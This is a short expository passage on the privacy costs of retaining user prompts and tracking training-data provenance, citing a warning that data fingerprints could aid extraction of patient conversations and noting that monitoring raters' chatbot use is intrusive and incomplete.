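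Privacy is harder to protect. Prompts may come from real users and contain personal details, so a developer that keeps every prompt also keeps those details. Huang and colleagues warn that the fingerprints that let an owner recognise its data in a model can also help an attacker extract the data. In the clinic's case, that data would be patients' conversations with their doctors. To record whether raters consulted a chatbot, a developer would have to monitor their screens or log their keystrokes, and would still miss a rater who asked the chatbot on a phone.
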